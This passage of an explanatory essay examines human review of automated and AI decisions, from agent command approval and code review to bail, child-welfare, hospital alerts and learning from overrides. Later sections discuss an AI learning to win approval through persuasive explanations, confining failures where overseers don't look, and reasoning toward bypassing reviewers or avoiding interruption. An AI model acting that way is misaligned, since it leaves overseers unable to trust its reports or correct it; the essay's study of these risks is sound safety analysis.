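The results offer little support for keeping a person as a second line of defence behind the automated check. The automated check let 116 commands through, and people stopped only 6 of them, about 5%. Together, the two would have caught 89.6%, hardly more than the automated check alone. The commands the software missed were apparently also hard for people to recognise. People who saw only a few prompts a day might do better.

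The 13.6% figure may not hold for reviewers in general. It comes from a company's study of its own product. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they had less reason to read the prompt than a developer who could lose a week of her own work. Some may have noticed the command and approved it anyway because they considered the test environment disposable.

Each person also saw only one dangerous command. The confidence interval for the whole group is narrow, from about 12% to 16%, but the data can't show whether a few testers would catch such commands consistently or every tester had a small chance of catching one. The fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than the same people over time. Anthropic does not report that the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts before it came may have been the ones who clicked fastest.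 Habituation is the most likely explanation, but a study that planted several commands per person at random points would provide better evidence for it.

The experiment also does not measure false overrides, so a tester who refused every prompt, or software that blocked everything, would have scored 100%. Anthropic had earlier reported that the software wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so small a sample, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

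These figures come from different versions of the software, so applying the break-even formula to them gives only a rough result. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the automated check stops 89% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. It then stops 0.89 dangerous actions for about every 4 harmless ones, which is worthwhile if a dangerous action does more than about 4.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. A false alarm usually makes the agent retry once, while a dangerous action can destroy a production database, so the check is easily worthwhile. The same article concedes that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards.

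Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users had chosen their own mode, and people who insist on manual approval may do riskier work. Another limitation is that an AI model did the grading.

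### Habituation or better code?

Evidence from people's normal work covers a longer period but is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, June 2026) examined how programmers review code written by AI agents on GitHub. An agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, and a reviewer approves it, asks for changes or only comments. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such requests.

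Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. In the first tenth, reviewers approved 27.9% of the time and asked for changes 11.2% of the time. By the last tenth, approvals had risen to 42.4% and requests for changes had halved to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

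The median time between an agent submitting code and a person reviewing it also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This includes the time a request spends waiting, so it could rise even if reviewers were rushing. Someone with a backlog may leave a request overnight and then approve it in a minute.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had rightly learned to trust the agents, a growing workload pushed them towards approval, or they had become habituated. They favour habituation combined with a growing workload, mainly because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those with stable rates wrote about as many as before. In their view, reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely.

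That argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers comment mostly to point out problems, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if everyone read every line. All four main agents received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues checked whether reviewers had become more lenient in general by looking at human-written code in the same projects. Approvals of that code fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so general leniency does not explain the pattern. But improving agents would produce the same contrast between agent-written and human-written code.

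Their better evidence is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval, while the calendar date contributed little. If the agents had improved, everyone should have approved more as the months passed. But experience and date are hard to separate, because each person's experience grows with time. People may also learn which tasks an agent does well and give it more of those, in which case experienced reviewers really would see better code. The requests did not get smaller, but size is a poor measure of difficulty.

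Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot show whether reviewers became habituated or learned justified trust, because it did not measure how many defects got through. Seeded errors could distinguish the two, if maintainers agreed to let someone plant the same kinds of defect in early and late requests. Habituated reviewers would catch fewer of the late defects, while reviewers who had learned justified trust would catch about as many as before.

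Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, showing them their approval trend beside data on later defects, and having someone inspect long runs of approvals. Rotation and defect data seem sensible under any of the explanations. Long runs are less informative when errors are rare. In the invented benefits office, even a perfect reviewer would approve 100 claims in a row about 13% of the time.

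### Overrides by judges and child-welfare staff

Tests with planted errors mostly measure detection. Two studies of public officials also show what happens when people overrule an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. For each defendant, an algorithm estimated the risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled it in 18% of 37,855 cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

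It is hard to tell whether judges were right to disagree with the algorithm, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Judges may also disagree simply because they want to release more people or fewer, which isn't a mistake. To account for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had picked the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They filled in the missing outcomes by relying on cases having reached judges more or less at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a certain score, so their cases show how that whole group behaves, and the team extrapolated from them.

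Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the weaker judges and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

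These results depend on the extrapolation and on the assumption that judges aim only to limit misconduct, as the law directs. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with other statistical methods and definitions of misconduct. They could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show which ones did.

Agreement with an algorithm also does not show that an official finds it convincing. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40%. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed the consequences of certain decisions for judges, who may, for example, expect less blame for a release that the algorithm supported. Angelova, Dobbie and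 Yang later found, in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Pretrial misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the extra scrutiny produced more agreement without noticeably better decisions.

The child-welfare study is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, and they needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation in the highest-risk cases. The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong values, often zeros, into the model, giving some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

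Staff often resisted scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. The investigations supported their choices, as more than half of the underscored families later received services, compared with 15% of the rest. Staff investigated families whose true score put them in the highest-risk group at about the same rate regardless of the displayed score.

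The staff did less well when scores were too high. They overruled the tool, by not investigating, in 43% of the cases that the fault had wrongly marked as highest-risk, compared with 34% of all cases marked as highest-risk. They had some ability to tell wrong scores from correct ones, but not much. The staff weren't supposed to follow the score every time, so overriding a correct score was not necessarily an error.

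De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff succeeded because they had heard the call, could look up the county's records themselves, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The screen showed a score with no explanation. Showing the inputs might have exposed the fault sooner, or it might have discouraged staff from checking the original records.

### Why the studies disagree

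Laboratory experiments also show mixed results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23.

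Both numbers are correct, and much of the disagreement about human oversight comes from quoting only one of them. If a hospital must have a doctor make the diagnosis, it wants to know whether AI helps the doctor. An office that could run its model without a reviewer wants to know whether adding one improves the results, which the 0.64 does not measure.

When people alone were better than the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One experiment used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They classified only 55% of hotel reviews correctly as real or fake alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%.

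The break-even formula helps explain this. The AI got 27 out of 100 bird pictures wrong, and people must have fixed at least 17 of those to reach 90%. On hotel reviews, they must have overturned at least 4 of its 73 right answers, and more if they also fixed some wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The invented benefits office is a harder case than either, because its model is right 98% of the time. Reviewers there would need to be very accurate or have information the model doesn't.

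The difference between the judges and the hotline staff is probably due mostly to the information they had. The wrong scores in Allegheny County came from bad data, and the staff could look up the correct data. A judge has to predict what a stranger will do in the coming months, and no record contains the answer. Most of the judges decided before the hearing, using a report that included everything the algorithm had used and a few other details. If so, reviewers in the invented office have a good chance of catching a misread payslip and a much poorer chance of catching an error about a claimant's excuse for a missed deadline.

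The studies also differ in what they count as an error. Anthropic's testers failed if they approved a command that the company's researchers had designed to look dangerous. The hotline staff succeeded if they moved towards the score the tool should have shown, though that score could have been a poor guide to the child's safety. Only the study of judges measured overrides against what people later did, and it had to estimate some of that behaviour.

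Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for and analysed experiments with generative AI, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong. Most of the experiments also tested people using AI to do a task, rather than people approving a finished decision.

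In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Gains over people working alone were also larger in experiments that included explanations, although explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis and the experiments on them described earlier were mostly disappointing. Neither finding establishes a cause, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

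The invented office could divide the work by having reviewers check only whether the model read the documents correctly, and having a second caseworker check every override. If the second caseworker upheld 9 of the 10 correct overrides and 4 of the 20 mistaken ones, the day would end with 15 wrong decisions instead of 30, for about 10 hours of extra work. However, reviewers might stop overriding to avoid the second check. The office would notice this from a falling detection rate on seeded errors, but not from the rise in its approval rate.

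## Learning from approvals and overrides

Suppose the model in the invented benefits office has a fault that makes it read gross pay as net pay on payslips from a large local employer. The fault causes 5 of the day's 20 wrong decisions, and reviewers catch half of those 5. Over a working year of 250 days, 625 wrong decisions caused by the fault get through. If somebody fixes the fault after 10 days, only 25 get through.

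The repair also saves work. At 15 minutes an override, correcting the 625 errors that reviewers catch takes 156 hours a year, while correcting 25 after the repair takes about six. Better reviewing alone can't match the repair, because a team that caught 90% of the errors would still let 125 through if its overrides never led to one.

### From an override to a repair

Five steps lead from a reviewer's override to a changed system. A static design can stop at any of them.

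| Step | What the invented office would do | How a static design stops there |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Save both answers, the documents and the version of the model | The log keeps only the final decision |
| Reason | Have the reviewer mark the payslip figure as misread | The screen has no field for a reason, or reviewers pick the first option |
| Verified label | Have a second caseworker decide the claim without seeing either answer | Nobody checks whether the override was right |
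| Update | Correct the payslip reader or retrain the model | Nobody has the job of acting on the findings |
| Retest | Compare the old and new versions on past claims | The office assumes that the change worked |

A recorded reason for each override helps a developer find the payslip fault. Reviewers who catch half the errors and overturn 2% of correct decisions produce about 300 overrides in ten days, of which 25 come from this fault. Without reasons, a developer would have to open all 300 files to find the pattern. If 25 entries give the reason as "payslip figure misread" and name the same employer, the pattern is obvious. An entry such as "reviewer disagrees" only repeats that there was an override.

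The office also needs to check the overrides, since about 200 of those 300 are reviewer mistakes. Some correct overrides shouldn't change the model either. A reviewer may have paid a claim because of an emergency that wasn't in the model's input, or because she disagrees with the rule itself, and reading payslips more accurately won't resolve that disagreement.

An update need not involve machine learning. A developer may be able to fix the misread field with one line of code. The office should then search past claims from that employer, because correcting the model does not reverse earlier refusals.

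For the retest, the office can run both versions on the last 1,000 claims and have a caseworker decide only the claims on which they differ. If 12 claims differ, the check takes four hours at 20 minutes each. The check reveals any new errors in the 1,000 claims, but not the errors that both versions make.

### What hospitals do with overridden alerts

Hospitals have recorded overrides for years. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software may interrupt with a warning about an allergy or a dangerous drug combination. The doctor can change the order or override the alert.

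Doctors usually override drug-safety alerts. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from one year at a large hospital in Alabama. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) report in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts about drug combinations in 2020.

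Many of the Alabama alerts were probably unnecessary. Only 9.7% were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs. In 52% of cases, the patient had already received the drug after staff recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital might safely suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts. But an earlier dose doesn't show that the patient tolerated the drug, and whoever gave it may have clicked past the same alert. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that habitual overriding could explain part of the pattern.

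The reasons physicians record for overriding alerts don't reliably explain the overrides. The most common reason in Alabama was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%, but physicians there said informally that they often expected a false alarm and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default. "Allergy information not correct", which would have been the most useful reason for repairing the records, made up 0.4%. A clinician in Boston described how allergy records become wrong: opioids cause itching, somebody once entered the itching as an allergy, and the alert now appears with every opioid order.

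*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers two Saudi hospitals, reports that prescribers selected no reason for 37.7% of overridden alerts. Another 43.3% had the reason "physician approved override", which only restates that the alert was overridden. Free text can be worse, as 68% of the 13,461 typed reasons were nonsense such as "CCCC".

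A hospital that treated every override as proof of a bad alert would also remove useful alerts. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides of drug-combination alerts in primary care to be inappropriate, because the combinations put patients at risk of harms such as seizures or severe drops in blood pressure. The doctors' most common reason for overriding was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and a hospital would have to check whether they did.

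Some override comments help reveal a fault in the alert. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that suggested insulin for emergency patients. Clinicians kept overriding it with comments such as "patient is already on insulin", which led researchers to find that the alert's logic missed some earlier doses. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee wrote 85,886 override comments in a year, an average of 239 for each alert. Hospitals usually leave these comments out of alert reviews because nobody has time to read them.

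Liu and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model, summarise clinicians' comments on eight alerts and compared the results with summaries by two physicians. Five experts rated the model's summaries as more complete (3.4 against 2.7 out of 5) and about equally accurate. Using the model reduces the work of reading comments, but the study did not test whether the summaries led to better alerts. The summaries also cannot recover a reason that a clinician never gave.

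Vanderbilt had already tried improving its alerts by hand. VUMC News' *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022) describes a programme that began in 2020 and asked clinicians to help. Participants followed ten steps, including reviewing alert data and clinical evidence, discussing changes with the people affected, and testing the changes before release. They turned off some alerts, corrected others, and showed some to fewer people. According to Vanderbilt University's notice of the same title (2022), a review of 20% of the rule-based alerts cut interruptive alerts by 15%.

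A few alerts often account for many of the overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The study excluded drug-allergy and drug-combination alerts. Staff overrode one of the eleven almost 300,000 times in six months. It prompted doctors to verify a patient's medications, and it fired whenever they opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it. The order of work caused these overrides, so training the software to predict them would not have fixed the cause. Four of the eight alerts with consistently high overrides existed to meet regulatory requirements, which clinicians can't change by overriding the alerts.

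Reviews of this kind need people with time and authority. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people who used or managed alerts at a Boston hospital. Staff were reluctant to add alerts but rarely changed or retired old ones, and a change could take months. A clinical lead said users could report problems only through a comment box, which was full of angry remarks. The interviewee from information systems thought a 20% acceptance rate for an alert was "really good". Only a small share of the people invited agreed to an interview, and they may have had stronger complaints than their colleagues.

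The best evidence that removing alerts can help patients comes from intensive care units in the Netherlands. Researchers there randomised when each unit switched to a tailored set of drug-combination alerts. After the switch, patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the team has published lists of the combinations that do and don't need alerts. The team tailored the alerts by clinical relevance, so the trial supports removing alerts chosen that way, but not automatically removing the ones doctors override most.

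### What an approval log would teach a model

The benefits office might skip the verification and retrain its model on the log, treating every approval as a right answer and every override as a correction. After a year, the log contains 1,250 claims with the payslip fault. Reviewers corrected half of them and approved the rest without noticing the error, so retraining would teach the model that the approved half were right. If reviewers had caught fewer than half, most of these examples would reinforce the fault.

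The rest of the log is no better for training, because with these reviewers about 3% of its answers are wrong, compared with 2% of the model's own. Some of the reviewers' random mistakes might cancel out in training, but missed errors that come from a single fault all bias the model in the same direction.

Leaving out the approvals removes these false lessons, but the office then knows the right answer only for claims that a reviewer overturned and a second caseworker checked. Researchers call such data selective labels, meaning that earlier decisions determined which cases have a known outcome. The model's real accuracy is 98%, but it appears to be 67% on the overridden claims, where the model was right on 20 of the day's 30, and 100% on the logged approvals.

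The standard example is bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that detaining a defendant hides the outcome a risk tool is meant to predict. A tool that learns only from released defendants learns from people judges already considered safer. Medicine has a similar problem, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to 1983 work on verification bias. If doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, those patients' results give a biased estimate of a cheaper test's accuracy.

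The distortion can build up when a model's decisions determine its future training data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a lender that accepts applicants whose model scores are above a threshold. The lender sees whether people repay only if it accepted them. If it trains the next model on them alone, a group that the first model scored too low may stay below the threshold, because the rejected applicants get no loans and so produce no repayment records that could correct the error.

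Unlike a judge or a lender, the benefits office can often still find the right answer in the file. It can have a caseworker decide ten randomly chosen approvals a day from scratch, which takes 3.3 hours. In a year, this would provide 2,500 verified answers and reveal about 26 missed errors. Only about six would involve the payslip fault, but once overrides point to a fault, the office can find more examples by searching similar claims.

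When no record shows what would have happened under a different decision, researchers have to estimate it. Angelova and colleagues did this for bail decisions by using differences between lenient and strict judges. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients whose potential for recovery nobody can observe after certain treatment decisions. It uses experts' estimates of what would have happened, and evaluates the model separately on the certain and uncertain cases. Using these estimates is better than ignoring the uncertain cases, but they can contain the same mistakes as the original decisions.

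### Learning from demonstrations, takeovers and edits

Robotics researchers have developed methods that make better use of human corrections. The best known is DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). It addresses a weakness of simply copying an expert. A good driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of how to get back. A system trained on these recordings that makes a small steering mistake soon reaches a position for which it has no example, and then makes a larger mistake.

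1. Train a first version on recordings of an expert doing the task.
2. Let the system act, possibly sharing control with the expert, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each situation.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier examples and retrain.
5. Repeat, then keep the version that performs best.

A system that copies an expert and makes a mistake with probability ε at each step can accumulate a total loss proportional to ε*T*² over *T* steps. With DAgger, the total loss grows in proportion to ε*T*, provided the expert could recover from a single mistake with limited additional loss. The difference can be large on a task of 100 steps.

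DAgger's expert gives an answer for every recorded situation instead of approving the system's proposal, so there is no approval to mistake for a correct answer. This takes a lot of time. In the benefits office, deciding one day's recorded claims from scratch would take 333 hours. The method is also awkward for physical tasks, since a person can't easily say how far they would have turned a wheel that isn't responding to them.

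In HG-DAgger, the "human-gated" variant that Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues published in 2019, the system drives while a person watches and decides when to take over. When the person thinks the system is getting into danger, they take control, drive back to safety and hand control back. The method adds only the person's driving to the training examples. It also measures how much several copies of the model disagreed just before each takeover, and uses this to estimate which situations are risky.

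HG-DAgger does not treat time without a takeover as proof that the system drove well, so it avoids the main trap in the approval log. But it learns nothing from a danger that the person misses. The operator in the Tempe crash was looking down and would have provided no useful example until it was too late.

Recent robots have improved with the help of human takeovers. In *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence trained a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The training combined demonstrations, the robots' own attempts, and corrections from people who took over by remote control. On some of the hardest tasks, it more than doubled how much work the robots completed in a given time and roughly halved their failure rate, though these gains can't be attributed to the corrections alone. The method also treated every human correction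 as a good action. That is reasonable when skilled operators can see the robot dropping a cup, but not in the benefits office, where two-thirds of overrides are mistakes.

Robots also have the advantage that success is often easy to detect. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined human takeovers with an automatic check of whether the robot had completed the task. Their robots reached near-perfect success rates after one to two and a half hours of training on each task. Whether a part fits in its slot doesn't depend on the supervisor's judgment. The office has no equivalent signal when it wrongly refuses a claimant who never appeals.

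For language-model agents, edits are often more informative than approvals. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to learn from them. The agent drafts a text and the user edits it. A language model then infers a preference that would explain the edit, such as "use short bullet points", and stores it with a description of the task. When a similar task comes up, the agent retrieves that preference and adds it to its instructions. This reduced editing in tests on summaries and emails, but in those tests another language model played the user. Real people are less consistent, and may leave a bad sentence alone because they are in a hurry.

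### Where the correction is kept

"The agent learns from feedback" can mean three quite different things, depending on where the correction goes.

| Place | What the correction affects | How to undo it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current session | The rest of the session | Start a new session | The next session repeats the mistake |
| Stored memory | Later tasks for which the system retrieves it | Edit or delete the entry | The system misses it or applies it to the wrong task |
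| Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts | Potentially every later answer | Restore an earlier version | It changes behaviour on unrelated tasks |

A stored note could stop a coding agent from proposing to delete the same folder in every new session, but somebody has to decide what the note says. "Do not delete this folder" is probably too narrow, and "never delete anything" will soon annoy the user. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that feedback may concern a single action, a misunderstood goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help, and that systems should treat these differently. If the user refuses an action without explaining why, the system can't tell which of these the refusal concerns.

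Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose storing human corrections in memory first and using them to update the model's weights later. Each correction becomes a pair of answers, one better and one worse, in the organisation's own records. The system retrieves relevant pairs to guide its next answers, and the organisation can reverse this guidance without changing the model. Once enough pairs have accumulated, they can be used to train the model, and the new version is rejected if quality falls. Weber and Taneja do not specify how many pairs are enough.

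Their evidence is thin. Both work for the company that developed the system. The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per test, with one language model scoring another. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received material describing how an expert works. When the topic changed, the score dropped to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. These gains came from better instructions and combining answers. The pilot did not test whether months of accumulated corrections improve the system.

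In the same design, a low correction rate helps an agent gain more autonomy, though a person must authorise each promotion. Weber and Taneja recognise that the rate may be low because the reviewer has stopped checking, so they recommend periodically seeding errors to test the reviewer. Without these tests, an inattentive reviewer could help promote the agent to a level where nobody reviews its work in advance.

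Correcting a system can also lower people's trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, asked people to check a simulated system that found objects in images. Some only marked its answers as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes it drew around the objects. Those who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, although its accuracy was the same for everyone. Telling people that their feedback was improving the system made no significant difference. The effect did not appear in a more subjective task, where people adjusted which words best identified a text's topic. A benefits office that asks for detailed corrections should therefore watch its false override rate, since reviewers who spend their day correcting mistakes may start to see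 mistakes that aren't there.

### When a system learns to win approval

Mitchell and colleagues describe a more serious danger. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and may count a user's approval as a sign of success. An alert overseer withholds approval from a plan that seems doubtful, but a tired one may accept any fluent explanation. Training on those approvals could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then find less to object to and look less closely, making their approvals even less informative.

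This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval is the target and approval differs from being right. Mitchell and colleagues connect it to evidence that people prefer and trust models that are too quick to agree with them. They also warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to those areas. This is an argument about what training could do, not a measurement of a system that has done it.

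The argument is plausible given the benefits office's numbers. Suppose a developer wants more approvals and can make one of two changes. Fixing the payslip fault removes 5 errors a day, of which reviewers were catching 2.5, so approvals rise by about 2.5. Rewriting the model's explanations to sound more convincing cuts the detection rate from 50% to 25%. Reviewers then catch 5 of the 20 daily errors instead of 10, so approvals rise by 5. The persuasive wording raises approvals twice as much as the repair, even though it lets through 5 more errors a day and the repair lets through 2.5 fewer.

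The same choice would arise in training that rewarded approvals, even if nobody had thought of it. Mitchell and colleagues accept training on human preferences only if somebody audits the approvals against independent measures of how well people oversee the system. They also suggest tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue. For the office, the simplest precaution is to reward the model only for answers that a second caseworker has verified.

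### Whether a system should learn from interruptions

A system that learns while people interrupt it might learn to avoid the interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or go outside to fetch more, which earns a larger reward. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside, so it loses the reward. The robot may learn to stay indoors even in dry weather, when its owner still wants it to fetch boxes.

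Orseau and Armstrong propose keeping interruptions from affecting what the agent learns about its task. During an interruption, the agent follows a different set of instructions, but its learning rule should still lead it towards the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Some standard methods, such as Q-learning, already do this, given enough exploration. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, so a forced stop does not lower the estimated value of the earlier choice. Sarsa instead uses the action that actually comes next, which may be the forced stop, so Orseau and Armstrong show how to modify it.

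Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of the same event in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their robot does not know exactly what the person wants, and the person's decision to switch it off is evidence about that. The model builds on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Mirsky and colleagues describe as a person and an agent pursuing a shared reward that the agent initially does not know.

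In the game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person always knows which case it is, they allow the good action and stop the bad one, so letting them decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is higher than either alternative.

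That result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth only 6 − 10*e*, which is less than the value of acting at once when *e* is above 40%.

The more accurate a system is, the fewer mistakes its reviewers can make before review does more harm than good. Suppose a right decision in the benefits office is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and a blocked one 0. If the model is 98% accurate, its decisions are worth 0.96 on average without review, and about 0.95 with reviewers who stop half the errors and block 2% of right decisions. A system that reasoned as in the off-switch game would therefore have a slight reason to bypass the reviewers. In this example, careless review both misses errors and weakens the system's reason to accept oversight.

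The two papers conflict less than they seem to because they assume different things about the reward and the reason for the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the agent has the right reward and that the person interrupts for a reason unrelated to the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the reward is uncertain and that the person's reason for interrupting is relevant to it. If a manager in the benefits office halts a payment run because the bank's computers are down, the model should learn nothing about claims. But if she halts it because the refusals look wrong, a model that doesn't learn from the halt will make the same refusals in the next run.

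They do conflict when nobody knows why the person intervened. The rain might be a temporary nuisance, or the owner might never want the robot to get wet. Discarding the interruption loses a possible lesson about the owner's wishes, while learning from it may teach the robot to avoid a useful job. A static design avoids the danger that concerns Orseau and Armstrong, because a model that never trains on overrides can't learn from them to avoid being overridden, but it also loses all the information they contain. Recording the reason for each interruption and having a person decide which ones become training examples keeps much of the benefit of both approaches, but learning is slower.

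### Fixed models and changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have a further reason to prefer models that don't learn from each correction, because evidence that a device is safe applies to the version tested. If a scanner's software changed after every radiologist's correction, two hospitals with the same scanner could soon be using different software. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that the AI-based medical software it had authorised typically used "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input.

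Users also learn where a fixed system fails. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) shows that even when an update makes a model more accurate, people working with the model can perform worse if the update introduces errors in cases where they had learned to trust it. In the benefits office, an updated model might read payslips correctly but start misreading tenancy agreements, which reviewers had stopped checking closely because the model had always got them right.

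A fixed model keeps its known faults too, and a full regulatory review of every repair takes time. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. According to the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, a plan for AI software has three parts:

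1. A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the FDA to review.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model and decide whether a new version passes.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks.

The device has to keep its intended use. A manufacturer might plan to retrain a scan-reading model on images from a new type of scanner and set a minimum accuracy for the new version. It couldn't use that plan to turn a tool that helps radiologists into one that diagnoses patients without them.

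This allows the device to learn between approved versions without letting each correction change it immediately. Safety still depends on the test data. If the manufacturer measured a new version by how often radiologists accepted its answers, a version that had become more persuasive but no more accurate could be approved under the plan.

The benefits office could write a similar plan for its own model. The plan might allow developers to retrain the payslip reader on verified claims and require them to test each new version on claims kept out of the training data. They would release a new version only if it fixed the fault and a caseworker found no serious new errors where its results differed from the old version's. They would keep the old version ready to restore. Under this plan, the office could fix the payslip errors within the ten days, but changing the income limit would require a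 separate decision by someone with the authority to make it.

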